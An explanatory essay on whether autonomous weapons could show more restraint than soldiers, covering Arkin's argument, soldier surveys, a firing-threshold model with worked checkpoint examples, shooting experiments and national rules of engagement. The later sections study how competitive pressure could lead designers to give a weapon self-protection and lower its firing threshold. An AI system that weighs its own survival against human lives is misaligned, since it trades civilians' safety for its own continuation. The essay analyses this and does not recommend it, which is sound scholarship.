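# Competitive pressure and restraint in autonomous weapons

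## Why a machine might hold its fire longer than a soldier

An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Governments and lawyers word the definition differently, but this version follows the United Nations and US Department of Defense definitions that Heller starts from in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. Some of these weapons are old, such as the Phalanx, an automatic gun that navies have long used to defend ships against incoming missiles. Others are recent, such as Russia's Lancet drone, which can circle an area and strike a preselected target by itself, although Heller adds that a human normally supervises it. In *Robots and Respect*, a 2016 article on the ethics of these weapons, Sparrow places the antipersonnel landmine at the simple end of the same spectrum, because a pressure sensor determines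 when it explodes.

An uncrewed system is a vehicle with nobody aboard, whether a remote pilot or its own software steers it. A Predator drone whose pilot picks the targets from Nevada is uncrewed but not an autonomous weapon.

The argument over whether autonomous weapons could spare civilians is easiest to follow through an example. Four soldiers stand at a checkpoint at dusk. A car approaches at 50 kilometres an hour and does not slow down at the warning sign. It will cover the last 100 metres in about seven seconds. The driver may have a bomb in the boot, or bad brakes, or may have children in the back seat and not have seen the sign.

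The soldiers' rules of engagement are their military's orders on when, where and against whom they may use force. These can be stricter than the law of war, as they were under American commanders in Afghanistan. Force protection means measures that reduce the risk to one's own people and equipment, such as the concrete blocks in the road, the soldiers' body armour and shooting early. Restraint means holding fire, or using less force than the law allows, to avoid harming people who may not be a threat. Each second the soldiers hold fire gives them a better look at the driver but lets the possible bomb get 14 metres closer.

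### Arkin's argument

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued in his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* that a robot in a soldier's place could take the risk of waiting before it fired. *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, an article he drew mainly from the book, gives six reasons why robots may one day behave better in battle than people do. The first is that they can act conservatively when they are unsure what they are looking at, because they need not be designed to put their own survival first, or to protect themselves at all, and a commander can sacrifice them without qualms. The other reasons are better sensors, the absence of fear and anger, freedom from the human tendency under stress to bend new information to fit old beliefs, faster use of information from many sources, and the chance that a robot in the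 squad would report its human colleagues' crimes.

Arkin put the same reason first in 2015, in his counterpoint in *The Case For Banning Killer Robots*, a debate in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*. He added the tactical point that a machine could take far more risk than a soldier to find out whether someone is hostile. At the checkpoint, it could roll forward to meet the car and look through the windscreen, which no sensible officer would ask a private to do.

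A person or machine fires when the probability that a contact is hostile exceeds the firing threshold. A machine's threshold can be higher than a soldier's because losing a machine matters less than a soldier's death. The restraint margin is the extra certainty that the machine can wait for.

Arkin judges robots against human soldiers, who he thinks set a low standard, and does not expect the robots to be perfect. *Robots in War* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2009) uses the same standard for the same reason and cites the same survey in support.

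### The 2006 survey of soldiers in Iraq

The fourth Mental Health Advisory Team of the Office of the US Army Surgeon General ran that survey in Iraq between 28 August and 3 October 2006, at the request of the general commanding the coalition forces. The Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008), a report to Congress, describes the team's purpose as assessing the mental health of soldiers and marines, examining the care available to them and recommending improvements. The team collected anonymous questionnaires from 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines, and held interviews and focus groups. This was the first survey in the series to cover ethics, according to the U.S. Army's *Gen. Petraeus Urges Troops to Adhere to Ethical Standards*.

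About a tenth of the soldiers and marines surveyed said they had unnecessarily hit or kicked a noncombatant or damaged Iraqi property. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect, and 17 per cent of all respondents thought troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. Well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade or to get important information. Misconduct was more common among troops who were angry, had seen heavy combat or had lost a member of their team.

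Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, set the soldiers' answers beside those from the next year's survey, and they barely moved:

| Soldiers' answers | 2006 (1,320 soldiers) | 2007 (2,195 soldiers) |
|---|---|---|
| Insulted or cursed noncombatants in their presence | 37% | 34% |
| Damaged or destroyed property without need | 13% | 14% |
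| Hit or kicked a noncombatant without need | 6% | 6% |
| Unit "modifies" the rules of engagement to accomplish the mission | 11% | 8% |
| Would report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant | 36% | 34% |
| Would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 44% | 41% |

The published accounts differ on at least one item. In Arkin's list, 45 per cent of soldiers did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person, which leaves 55 per cent who would, but the table gives 44 per cent. The figures also rely on soldiers' own reports of their conduct, and soldiers have reasons to understate misconduct even on an anonymous form.

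A larger difficulty is that none of the twelve survey findings Arkin quotes measures how often soldiers shot the wrong person, or how sure they were when they fired. The findings concern anger, contempt and loyalty to comrades, and a soldier who kicks a civilian is not protecting himself. The survey therefore gives some support to Arkin's claim that a machine without anger would behave better, but almost none to his claim that a machine without a life to lose would wait longer before firing.

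Soldiers' conduct can also improve. Warner and colleagues studied an infantry brigade in Iraq whose officers led their soldiers through 60 to 90 minutes of discussion built around film clips, including the village search in *Platoon*. Before the training, 13.6 per cent of the soldiers surveyed reported needless damage to property; about three months afterwards, 5.0 per cent of a fresh sample did. The share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant rose from 36.0 to 58.9 per cent. The study compares one brigade at two points in a long deployment, so something other than the training may explain part of the change. Still, Arkin's comparison seems too pessimistic in assuming that soldiers will stay roughly as they were in 2006.

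### Restraint from having nothing to lose, and restraint by rule

Most of Arkin's engineering went into a different source of restraint, a written rule. He and his colleagues built a prototype "ethical governor" and ran it in simulation. They named it after the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the engine within safe limits.

The governor sits between the software that proposes an action and the hardware that fires. When the software proposes a shot, the governor compares the certainty of the sensors' classification of the target, for example as a "combatant", with a threshold that people set before the mission. If the certainty is too low, the robot holds fire, though it may manoeuvre for a better view. If it is high enough, the governor checks a list of prohibitions drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and blocks the shot if any applies. It then blocks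 the shot unless the mission's orders oblige the robot to fire in that situation. Finally, it searches for the weapon and firing position that would stop the target with the least harm to anything nearby. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) adds a way for a human to override a prohibition, provided that the human formally accepts responsibility.

This mechanism does not depend on the machine having no life to lose. An army could fit a governor to a drone with a human pilot, and soldiers are already subject to similar written rules. How cautious the rule is also depends on who writes it. The robot at the checkpoint lets the car keep coming if the threshold is 95 per cent, but the same software may open fire if it is 50. *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*, an essay on Arkin's side of the debate, grants that other militaries could make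 "fire" the default where Arkin's design makes it "no fire".

Part of Arkin's case is that a machine has nothing to lose. This is supposed to be the only part that designers don't have to build in, because a machine has no fear of death unless they give it some equivalent. Strictly speaking, the advantage comes from having no one on board rather than from autonomy, since a remotely controlled robot has just as little at stake.

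Arkin and colleagues hold that robots "can and should value civilian lives above their own continued existence", but they concede that there is "no guarantee" that anyone will build them that way. They also allow a robot to defend human soldiers under attack, which is a broad exception. If soldiers are standing behind the robot at a barrier, a bomb threatens them as well, and the robot has nearly the same reason to shoot early as they do.

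In his 2015 article, Arkin wants robots to work alongside soldiers, not replace them. He would limit them to narrow missions in high-intensity wars between states and keep them out of counterinsurgencies, so that they seldom meet civilians. This caution is sensible while the technology is immature, but it rules out, at least for now, using robots at checkpoints in occupied towns, where a few extra seconds of patience would probably save the most people.

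### Would patience help?

Sparrow objects that robots cannot tell legitimate targets from illegitimate ones well enough. A machine that hunts armed men has to distinguish a rifle from a metal tube or a folded umbrella. It also has to distinguish a badly wounded soldier, whom the law protects, from one lying in ambush, and the two may look identical to all its sensors. Software has become much better at recognising objects since Sparrow wrote in 2016, which weakens the umbrella example. The wounded soldier is a better example because he differs from the soldier in ambush in what he is about to do.

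The restraint margin depends on whether the software can learn more about the driver from, for example, three more seconds of video. If it cannot, the robot waits three seconds and then guesses. It could refuse to fire whenever it was in doubt, which would be safe for the driver, but if it was always in doubt, it would never stop a bomb, and its owner would soon want to replace it.

Arkin lists target discrimination among the "daunting problems" still to solve. His defenders answer that this is a matter for experiment, and that difficulty varies with the task. *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* gives the red cross on a hospital roof as an easy case, and an autonomous checkpoint sentry as an example of a machine that would need far more sophisticated judgement.

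Another objection is that a machine may see well and still have no reason to care what it sees. Fear pushes a soldier to shoot early, but he may also hold fire out of pity when he glimpses a child. A machine has neither fear nor pity. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, write that such machines are "not sensitive to vulnerability" and have no conception of the value of a life. Whether a machine holds fire therefore depends on what its designers built into it.

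Drone crews offer a partial test of whether safety alone makes people careful, since they too run no risk from their targets. Arkin cites documented abuses involving Predator and Reaper drones, and he worries that distance produces a "numbed killing". The essay defending him disputes this, arguing that crews often watch a target for hours, see his wife and children, and suffer high rates of post-traumatic stress. Safety removes one reason to shoot too soon, but this mixed evidence does not suggest that it produces restraint by itself.

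### Heller and his critics

In 2023, Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, published the fullest recent defence of Arkin's position. He argues that critics compare machines with a soldier who sees accurately, reasons coolly and controls his anger, and that no such soldier exists. Decades of psychological research show that people anchor on first impressions, trust themselves too much and notice what confirms their suspicions, and that danger makes these biases worse. A guard who has been warned about a white car may assume the next one carries a bomber. Heller concludes that machines will eventually comply with the law of war better than soldiers do. He thinks they can do so without compassion, because the law does not require it and because stress and anger do more harm in combat than compassion does good.

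He also rejects the idea that killing is ethical only if the killer risks his own life, since bomber crews and snipers would fail that test too. He finds the objection that democracies may go to war more easily if fewer soldiers die the most persuasive.

Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic, both members of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, reply that Heller compares real humans with an ideal machine. They traced one of his accuracy figures, 94.78 per cent for object recognition, to a company's own material, and another, "nearly 95%" for spotting weapons, to a promotional video for a product meant for shopping malls and hotels. They call the belief that machines will morally outperform humans "an article of faith". That is a fair comment on those figures, but it does not show that machines would do worse, and Schwarz and Renic themselves describe the technical question as open.

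Their remarks on how armies use targeting software bear more directly on patience. They cite reporting on the American Project Maven, in which software nominates targets and a person approves as many as 80 an hour, or one every 45 seconds. Maven is not an autonomous weapon, because a human still approves every target, but its use is some evidence of what the buyers value. Heller lists precision, speed and force protection as the advantages that drive states to build autonomous weapons. An army that buys machines for speed has little reason to let them wait the extra seconds that Arkin's robot could.

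### The worry in four links

Suppose a robot at a checkpoint does wait where a soldier would have fired. People on the other side will notice, and some will use the delay to drive a bomb up to the barrier or to disable the robot and carry it off. After enough losses, its owner will ask the designers to make it protect itself, and they will lower its threshold for firing. The robot will then fire as quickly as a frightened soldier would, including at a family whose car fails to slow down.

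The story has four links:

1. The restraint margin exists: machines can and do wait for more certainty than soldiers would.
2. Opponents exploit it.
3. Designers respond with self-protection, which covers anything a machine does to avoid destruction, damage or capture, from evasion to firing first.
4. Self-protection removes the margin.

The pessimistic conclusion requires every link in the chain to hold. If each had an independent 70 per cent chance of holding, the whole chain would hold only about 24 per cent of the time. The links are probably not independent, because an army that loses many robots through the second has more reason to bring about the third. But any link can fail. A robot may be so cheap that its owner accepts the loss and changes nothing, or its designers may add thicker armour and leave the firing threshold where it was.

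## How the value placed on survival sets the firing threshold

A machine that follows a simple decision rule will wait for more certainty before firing than a soldier will, provided its owner minds losing it less. The rule is an illustration with invented numbers and does not describe the software of any real weapon.

A guard at the checkpoint watches a car approach. Let p be the probability that the driver is hostile, L the loss the guard avoids by stopping a real attacker, and C the cost of shooting someone harmless. Firing has an expected benefit of pL and an expected cost of (1 − p)C, so it pays when

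pL > (1 − p)C

Collecting the terms in p gives p(C + L) > C, so the firing threshold, p\*, is

p\* = C / (C + L)

Suppose that C is 100 for every guard, so their thresholds differ only because of L. A crew of soldiers whose lives are also worth 100 should fire when p passes 0.50. A costly robot worth 50 should fire when p passes 0.67, and a cheap robot worth 5 should fire only when p passes 0.95. The cheap robot's restraint margin over the crew is 45 percentage points.

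Doctors have used this formula for decades. *The threshold model revisited* explains that Pauker and Kassirer's model finds the probability of disease at which treating and not treating a patient are equally good. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* writes that probability as 1/(1 + benefit/harm), which is the same expression with the benefit of treatment as L and its harm as C. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of a doctor who may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but who wants near certainty before starting chemotherapy.

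Engineers can measure how often a sensor errs, but not C or L. A report on airport screening by CREATE (2022), a research centre at the University of Southern California, calls the acceptable trade-off between the two kinds of error "an inherently subjective value judgment". An army that set C at 25 would give its crew a threshold of 0.20 and its cheap robot 0.83. The law of war does not set the threshold. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) questions treating the certainty that the law requires as one fixed level of "certain enough".

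### A thousand cars

Suppose 1,000 cars approach the checkpoint, and 20 of the drivers are attackers. At each look, the guard's sensor flags 90 per cent of attackers and 5 per cent of harmless drivers, and the looks are independent. The guard fires once p exceeds the threshold, provided every look so far has flagged the driver.

| Positive looks before firing | Attackers stopped, of 20 | Harmless drivers shot, of 980 | Probability that the driver is hostile |
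|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 49 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 16.2 | 2.45 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 14.6 | 0.12 | 0.99 |

One positive look is weak evidence because attackers are so rare that the 49 false alarms outnumber the 18 real ones. No guard should fire on it. After two positive looks p is 0.87, which is enough for the crew and the costly robot to fire, but the cheap robot waits for a third. Waiting lets through 1.6 more attackers and spares 2.3 harmless people. The costly robot's threshold is 0.67 and the crew's is 0.50, but they fire in the same cases because no look leaves p between those values, so the robot's higher threshold spares nobody.

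Psychologists call this kind of calculation signal detection theory, which separates how well an observer can tell two things apart from how readily the observer acts. *"Utilizing" Signal Detection Theory* (Lynn and Barrett, 2014) gives the general formula, which combines the payoffs with the base rate, the share of all contacts that are hostile. In the checkpoint example, the evidence must be 49 times likelier to come from an attacker than from a harmless driver before the crew fires, 98 times likelier for the costly robot and 980 times for the cheap one. Each positive look is 18 times likelier to come from an attacker (90 per cent divided by 5), so two positive looks together are 324 times likelier and three are 5,832 times likelier.

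Lynn and Barrett also warn against judging an observer by accuracy, because accuracy counts both kinds of error equally. At the checkpoint, firing after two looks and firing after three are both right about 99.4 per cent of the time, yet firing after two kills twenty times as many harmless people. A guard that never fired would be 98 per cent accurate. Sellers' accuracy figures, such as those Schwarz and Renic traced, are therefore weak evidence of restraint.

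The base rate matters as much as the payoffs, and soldiers can get it wrong. If a warning persuades them that one driver in ten is an attacker, a single positive look raises their estimate of p to 0.67 and they fire. If the true rate is still one in fifty, they shoot 49 harmless people instead of 2.45. The cheap robot, given the same false figure, fires after two looks instead of three.

*How Prior Information and Police Experience Impact Decisions to Shoot* (Johnson, Cesario and Pleskac, 2018) describes a case in which a false warning may have had this effect. In November 2014 a dispatcher sent an American police officer to a report of someone pointing a gun at people. The officer arrived and within seconds shot Tamir Rice, a 12-year-old who was playing with an airsoft pistol.

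Training can also distort people's estimate of the base rate. The drill in *Examining cognition in action* (2025) had 25 trials in which participants should shoot and five in which they should not. That mix is reasonable for testing reactions, but anyone who applied it at the checkpoint would start at p = 0.83, high enough to fire before looking. Harman, Zhang and Greening (2019), in *Basic Processes in Dynamic Decision Making*, recommend more police training scenarios that end peacefully, so that officers do not come to think a rare danger is common.

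### Do people in danger shoot sooner?

The rule predicts that a person will fire on weaker evidence when an attacker threatens him personally. Shooting experiments can test this prediction, which the 2006 survey of soldiers in Iraq could not. Some experiments separate the estimate of danger from the decision to act, as the rule does. For example, in *When the response does not match the threat*, Biggs, Pettijohn and Gardony used some tasks to measure how threatening a person seemed and others to measure the response.

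*The Police Officer's Dilemma* (Correll, Park and colleagues, 2002) introduced the standard experiment, a simple video game built to study racial bias. Forty students saw men holding either guns or harmless objects such as phones, and had 850 milliseconds to press "shoot" or "don't shoot". They gained 10 points for shooting an armed man and 5 for not shooting an unarmed one. They lost 20 for shooting an unarmed man and 40 for failing to shoot an armed one, a weak imitation of an officer's risk of death. These payoffs make L 50 and C 25, which gives a threshold of 0.33. As this threshold predicts, the students leaned towards shooting. They shot about 7 per cent of the unarmed men and failed to shoot about 3 per cent of the armed ones. They also shot armed Black men more quickly than armed white men, which the payoffs cannot explain because they were the same for both.

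*Shoot or don't shoot* (Nieuwenhuys, Savelsbergh and Oudejans, 2012) tested 36 police officers using a cannon that fired small plastic bullets, a threat closer to getting shot than losing points is. On a life-size screen, suspects either drew a gun and fired or showed empty hands and surrendered. In one condition the cannon shot at the officers' legs when a suspect was armed, and in the other it was off. The officers shot about 18 per cent of the surrendering suspects when the cannon was on and 12 per cent when it was off, according to *The Anxiety Bias*, a summary by tacticalscience. They looked in nearly the same places in both conditions.

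This is the best direct evidence that a guard with nothing to lose would shoot fewer harmless people. However, a stinging pellet is a much smaller threat than a car bomb, and the experiment did not include a machine. It also does not show whether the officers were calculating or merely frightened. Their mistaken shots came about a tenth of a second sooner than their correct ones, which suggests that they often fired before they could have seen the suspect's hands. A machine without fear would avoid that error, but so would a machine with a high L if it waited until it could see the hands.

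An experiment on 79 American soldiers appears to contradict this result. *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty* (Cantelon, Navarro and colleagues, 2024) describes a test in which soldiers in a virtual town told friend from enemy by camouflage pattern, wearing a belt that gave them an electric shock whenever they made a mistake. The threat of a shock did not make them readier to shoot. One possible explanation under the rule is that the belt punished shooting a friend as well as sparing an enemy, so it raised C along with L. If the two errors mattered equally to begin with, an equal penalty on both leaves the threshold at 0.50. But the paper acknowledges that the shocks may also have been too mild or too predictable, and earlier experiments with shocks did find a shift towards shooting.

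Their other result bears more directly on patience. When they blended the two camouflage patterns, so that each figure wore 65 per cent of its own side's pattern and 35 per cent of the other's, the share of friends shot rose from about 12 per cent to 27. The soldiers could still partly tell the sides apart, since they shot about 77 per cent of the enemies, but they had also become readier to shoot. A guard with a threshold of 0.95 would normally hold fire more often when contacts are harder to identify, because fewer of them can reach that level of certainty.

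Tiredness has a similar effect. In *Experimental sleep loss, racial bias, and the decision criterion to shoot*, sleep-deprived people were more ready to shoot but no worse at telling armed men from unarmed ones. A machine has an advantage here, whatever its price, because it does not need sleep.

### Repeated looks and the cost of waiting

The checkpoint example favors the robot that waits because it assumes that each look provides independent evidence. Suppose the 49 harmless drivers who trigger the first alarm do so because their brakes have failed. Their brakes will still be broken at the second and third looks. If each look repeats the first, p stays at 0.27 however long the robot waits, but software that assumes independence calculates 0.99 and shoots all 49 drivers, even with a threshold of 0.95.

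Some harmless people look hostile throughout an encounter. In *Perception during use of force and the likelihood of firing*, 24 participants faced role players before close-combat training. All 24 shot the armed attacker, six shot an unarmed man who behaved aggressively, and two shot an unarmed man who stayed passive.

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the general problem that a robot becomes overconfident when it treats related measurements as independent. One remedy is covariance intersection, which combines estimates without assuming anything about how they are related, at some loss of precision. Another is to keep comparing the robot's actual errors with the errors it predicts. Adding a different kind of sensor may help more than collecting another second of the same video.

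Each further look also takes time. If a look takes two seconds, a car approaching at 50 kilometres an hour and first seen at 100 metres is 44 metres away after two looks and 17 after three. In earlier experiments that Johnson and colleagues describe, participants gathered more evidence before deciding if they were given longer to respond.

The formula compares firing now with never firing, so it leaves out the option of looking again, which changes the comparison with soldiers. If each attacker who gets past the crew and each harmless driver shot counts as a loss of 100, the total loss per 1,000 cars is 625 when firing after two looks and 554 when firing after three. If the third look added no other loss, the soldiers should take it too, and the cheap robot would have no advantage over them.

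In the example, the soldiers should fire after two looks only if the chance that an attacker would set off the bomb during a third exceeds about 5 per cent. For the costly robot the threshold is about 21 per cent, and the cheap robot should take the third look even if an attacker would certainly destroy it in the meantime. An army's willingness to lose a machine is therefore most useful where waiting is dangerous and another look would still provide information. Where waiting is safe, the army could get the same restraint by ordering its soldiers to wait.

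### Guarding itself and guarding people

L covers everything the attacker would destroy, which may be worth much more than the robot. If the cheap robot is beside the soldiers and one bomb would destroy it and kill them, L rises from 5 to 105. The threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.49, slightly below that of the soldiers alone, so the robot's low price hardly affects it.

A robot can hold its fire only if it is guarding nothing but itself. Arkin lets his robots defend soldiers, so many of them would be guarding people at least some of the time. L is also high for a cheap robot guarding an ammunition store or a ship.

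Placing the robot farther ahead of the crew can partly raise the threshold again. If only one in five of the attackers who get past the robot reaches the crew, L is 25, made up of 5 for the robot and 20 (a fifth of 100) for the soldiers. The threshold is then 0.80, and the robot still fires after two looks. It could wait for a third look only if it stood farther forward or the soldiers had better walls.

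### When attackers disguise themselves

Suppose attackers learn what triggers the sensor and adapt, for example by slowing down at the sign and driving an ordinary family car. Each look now flags only 50 per cent of them, but still flags 5 per cent of harmless drivers. Requiring two positive looks before firing then stops 5 of the 20 attackers, and requiring three stops only 2.5.

Each look now supplies a factor of 10 instead of 18. Two looks supply 100, just above the 98 that the costly robot needs, and three supply 1,000, just above the cheap robot's 980. The guards therefore fire after the same number of looks as before. If the disguise were slightly better, so that each look flagged 49 per cent of attackers, the costly robot would need a third look and the cheap one a fourth. Lynn and Barrett find more generally that as targets become harder to distinguish, an observer who already leans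 towards holding fire should lean further that way.

The cheap robot's owner sees 17.5 attackers per 1,000 cars get through, up from 5.4. Going back to two looks would stop 2.5 more of them, saving robots worth 12.5 on the owner's scale, but it would kill 2.3 more harmless people, a loss of 233 on the same scale. An owner who still held the original values would therefore keep the threshold unchanged. But the owner pays for every lost robot, while the 2.3 people are an estimate of deaths that have not happened, so the designer is under pressure to reduce robot losses.

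Of the designer's several options, better sensors are the most attractive. If they cut false alarms from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, two looks give a p of 0.98 even against disguised attackers, so the cheap robot can fire one look earlier and still shoot only 0.1 harmless people. But better sensors also make the robot more expensive, which raises L.

A cheaper robot waits longer before firing. A robot worth 1 has a threshold of 0.99 and needs four looks, by which time nearly 19 of the 20 attackers have got through. Its owner loses about 19 on the same scale, less than the 27 lost to undisguised attackers when each robot was worth 5. Military planners call such a machine attritable, meaning cheap enough that its owner accepts losing it. This suits a robot that scouts or carries supplies, but a sentry that stops only about one attacker in twenty provides little protection.

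Non-lethal force lowers C. If the robot can raise a spike strip that does 1 unit of harm to a harmless driver instead of 100, its threshold drops to 0.17 and it can act after a single look. It then stops half the disguised attackers and punctures the tyres of 49 harmless drivers. This assumes that the strip stops a bomber as reliably as a bullet would. If it works only half the time, the threshold rises to 0.29 and one look is no longer enough.

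The designer can also raise L itself, so that the software treats a robot worth 5 as if it were worth 50. The threshold falls to 0.67, and the robot fires on disguised attackers after two looks. It stops 5 of them instead of 2.5, and shoots 2.45 harmless people instead of 0.12. Unlike the other changes, this one needs no new hardware.

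## How rules of engagement divide risk between soldiers and civilians

Armies already decide how much a soldier's survival should count against a stranger's life. They do so in words rather than by choosing a value for L, mainly in the self-defence provisions of their rules of engagement. Letting soldiers fire at the first sign of danger, instead of making them wait until someone shoots at them, shifts risk from soldiers to civilians.

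### The US Standing Rules

The baseline for US forces is the Standing Rules of Engagement, which the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issues as Instruction 3121.01B. The rules cover US operations abroad from peacekeeping to war, and commanders add orders for each mission. The latest version dates from 2005, according to Just Security, an online law journal. *Hegseth’s 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (2026) still treats it as the main reference on American self-defence. Parts of the rules are secret, but the Department of Defense (2023) released a copy that includes the core passages.

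US forces may use force in self-defence in response to a hostile act or hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other people or property that it has designated. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force against any of them. Both definitions also cover force, or the threat of it, that impedes the mission of US forces. In these definitions, "imminent" does not necessarily mean "immediate or instantaneous". Troops at any level may judge whether force is imminent from the facts they know at the time.

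A driver who ignores the sign at a checkpoint has not attacked anyone, so the soldiers may fire only if they conclude that he has shown hostile intent. The rules don't specify how likely hostile intent must be before they fire. In practice, that threshold depends on the soldiers' training, orders and recent experience.

When time and circumstances permit, the soldiers should warn the driver and give him a chance to stop. If they do fire, they may use more force than he threatens, but no more than they need to respond decisively.

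For political, military or legal reasons, commanders can restrict the force used to accomplish a mission. The *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a manual for US military lawyers, stresses that these restrictions do not affect a unit commander's "inherent right and obligation" to defend the unit. The rules treat an individual soldier's self-defence as part of the unit's, however, so his commander may limit it. A lieutenant can therefore order the four soldiers to hold fire until he gives the word, although he must still defend them as a unit.

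Because such rules use the word "obligation", a commander can also be held accountable for failing to use force, as Henderson and Cavanagh point out in *Unit Self-Defence*. An officer who waits and loses four soldiers may have to explain himself to a board of inquiry, which gives him a personal reason to fire early.

### Self-defence in European armies

French, German and British soldiers take their right of self-defence from their countries' criminal law. *When Looks Could Kill* (Gaston, 2017) compares how these three armies and the American one applied self-defence in Afghanistan. Under French law, the response must be necessary, immediate and strictly proportionate to the attack, and the soldier must be able to identify the attacker. French troops facing a violent, partly armed mob in Kosovo could not fire in self-defence because they could not pick out an individual attacker.

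These armies can also fire in response to hostile acts or hostile intent that fall short of an immediate attack, but they class this as offensive force. Commanders must authorise it and can withdraw the authority. An American soldier can do much of this in self-defence, so a headquarters order restricting offensive force affects him less.

Gaston drew on more than 75 interviews with soldiers, commanders, military lawyers and outside observers, held in 2012 and from 2014 to 2016. The interviewers usually asked about the same five scenarios. The table gives the typical answers for three of the groups, though the answers varied with the place and the threat.

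| May soldiers fire ... | American | French | British after mid-2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| before anyone fires at them? | Yes | Mostly no | Generally no |
| at a man who has just shot at them and dropped his weapon? | Yes | No, unless he seems to be regrouping | No |
| at a man carrying a mortar or similar weapon? | If he takes steps to use it | No | Generally no |
| at someone who may be burying a bomb? | With evidence of a threat | Only with specific authority | No |
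| at an unarmed man who seems to be reporting their position by phone? | If other signs show an imminent threat | Only with specific authority | No |

The rules themselves seem to affect when soldiers can fire, though national temperament could explain some of these differences. Britain and Germany both changed their rules during the war. British soldiers who served before the rules tightened in mid-2007 could fire in most of the scenarios, much like the Americans. Germany loosened its rules in 2009. A German commander who served before and after that change recalled that at the start of the year his troops would have waited for an armed man to shoot, but by late summer they could fire first. This evidence comes from answers to hypothetical questions rather than records of actual shooting.

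### The cost of broad and narrow readings

Gaston concludes that broad interpretations of self-defence and hostile intent were a leading cause of civilian casualties in Afghanistan, and that the American interpretation carried the greatest risk. An investigator she interviewed called the American use of hostile intent "one of the main drivers" of civilian casualties in 2011 and 2012. In one case, four women were cutting grass on a hilltop with sickles. A platoon commander mistook the sickles for weapons, and his troops fired an anti-tank missile at the women. In another case, US Marines shot a man crossing a river with a yellow fuel can because insurgents also used such cans to make bombs.

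The study does not give the number of civilians that each army killed per patrol or per encounter. American units often fought in more violent districts, and their tours lasted 12 to 18 months, compared with four to six for many European units. They also had better eavesdropping equipment, which they could use to confirm that a man on a phone was directing an attack. A simple comparison of armies would not separate the effect of the rules from the effects of these differences.

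Experience also changed how soldiers interpreted the same behaviour. An American commander recalled that early in the Iraq war, "just having a shovel was enough" to get a man shot in some areas. Soldiers later learned that Iraqi farmers dig at night to avoid the heat. In the terms of the checkpoint example, they had corrected their estimate of how often a man with a shovel is an attacker, so they could shoot less without valuing their own lives any less. But soldiers from all four countries told Gaston that troops took fewer chances again just before going home.

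Narrow rules can also endanger soldiers. A British soldier told Gaston that they brought "a much higher risk of guys going home in bodybags", and a journalist described British troops pinned down for 45 minutes without supporting fire. Civilians can suffer too. In the Central African Republic, armed gangs who knew that French soldiers could not intervene threw pieces of their victims' flesh at the soldiers. Soldiers in Afghanistan reported that Taliban fighters knew the rule against shooting unarmed men, so they would fire and then drop their weapons. This supports the second step in the worry, that opponents exploit restraint, although Gaston does not measure how often it happened or how many soldiers died because of it.

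Armies differ in whether they open fire sooner after losing soldiers. After an ambush killed ten French soldiers in 2008, French troops seem to have patrolled less often or waited for full air cover, while their rules for opening fire stayed as strict as before. This protected the soldiers but probably left villages with fewer patrols. By contrast, in September 2009, after the German army's heaviest casualties in decades, German troops near Kunduz bombed two stranded fuel trucks, treating them as an "immediate threat" to their base, and killed 100 to 150 people. A German commander blamed the bombing on a siege mentality.

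### Corn's objection to the American rules

In *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense?*, Corn (2016) argues that the American rules apply a standard meant for nations to individual soldiers. Corn, a US Army lawyer who had worked on a draft revision of the rules, traces them to instructions from the 1980s, written mainly to protect aircraft-carrier groups from a surprise attack by the Soviet navy. An attack on a warship could be the start of a war, so their drafters borrowed the language of a state's right to defend itself under the United Nations Charter.

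Even at sea, it was hard to balance the risk to sailors against the risk to civilians. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the frigate USS *Stark*, which did not defend itself, and killed 37 sailors. Fourteen months later the cruiser USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking aircraft and shot it down, killing 290 people. The Joint Chiefs revised the rules of engagement in October 1988 in light of both disasters.

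Corn's main objection is that a soldier on duty acts for the state, as a police officer does, and not as a private person with a natural right to survive. The state can therefore decide when he may use force. Many soldiers have come to believe otherwise because of the phrase "inherent right", and Corn thinks this has helped to turn self-defence into a licence to attack. In the second battle of Fallujah in 2004, US Marines had orders that declared no enemy force hostile and restricted them to self-defence. But the same orders treated anyone openly carrying a weapon as showing hostile intent unless there was evidence to the contrary, so the Marines could attack armed people on sight and call it self-defence.

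He writes that the Marines showed great restraint, and that the law of war would have justified most such attacks anyway. But he worries that soldiers keep the habit after the battle ends. Some who went to Haiti in 2010 to help with disaster relief arrived with the aggressive idea of self-defence they had learned in Afghanistan.

His proposed wording would allow deadly force only as a last resort, when "strictly necessary" against violence likely to cause death or grievous injury. It would also drop the clause that counts interference with the mission as a hostile act.

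Waters, a captain in the Royal Australian Navy, would like his own country's rules to move in the opposite direction. Australian orders can limit or cancel a ship's authority to defend itself, although a corporal on patrol always keeps the right to defend himself. When Waters trained warfare officers, he found it hard to invent a threat serious enough to make them fire first. They usually took the first hit and asked for wider authority. He considers this unrealistic against modern missiles, because a ship may not survive the first hit.

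The two positions are compatible. A ship's captain facing an approaching missile boat could lose a large crew and may not get a chance to look again, whereas a patrol watching a man with a shovel can often wait or ask for advice.

### Warnings at checkpoints in Iraq

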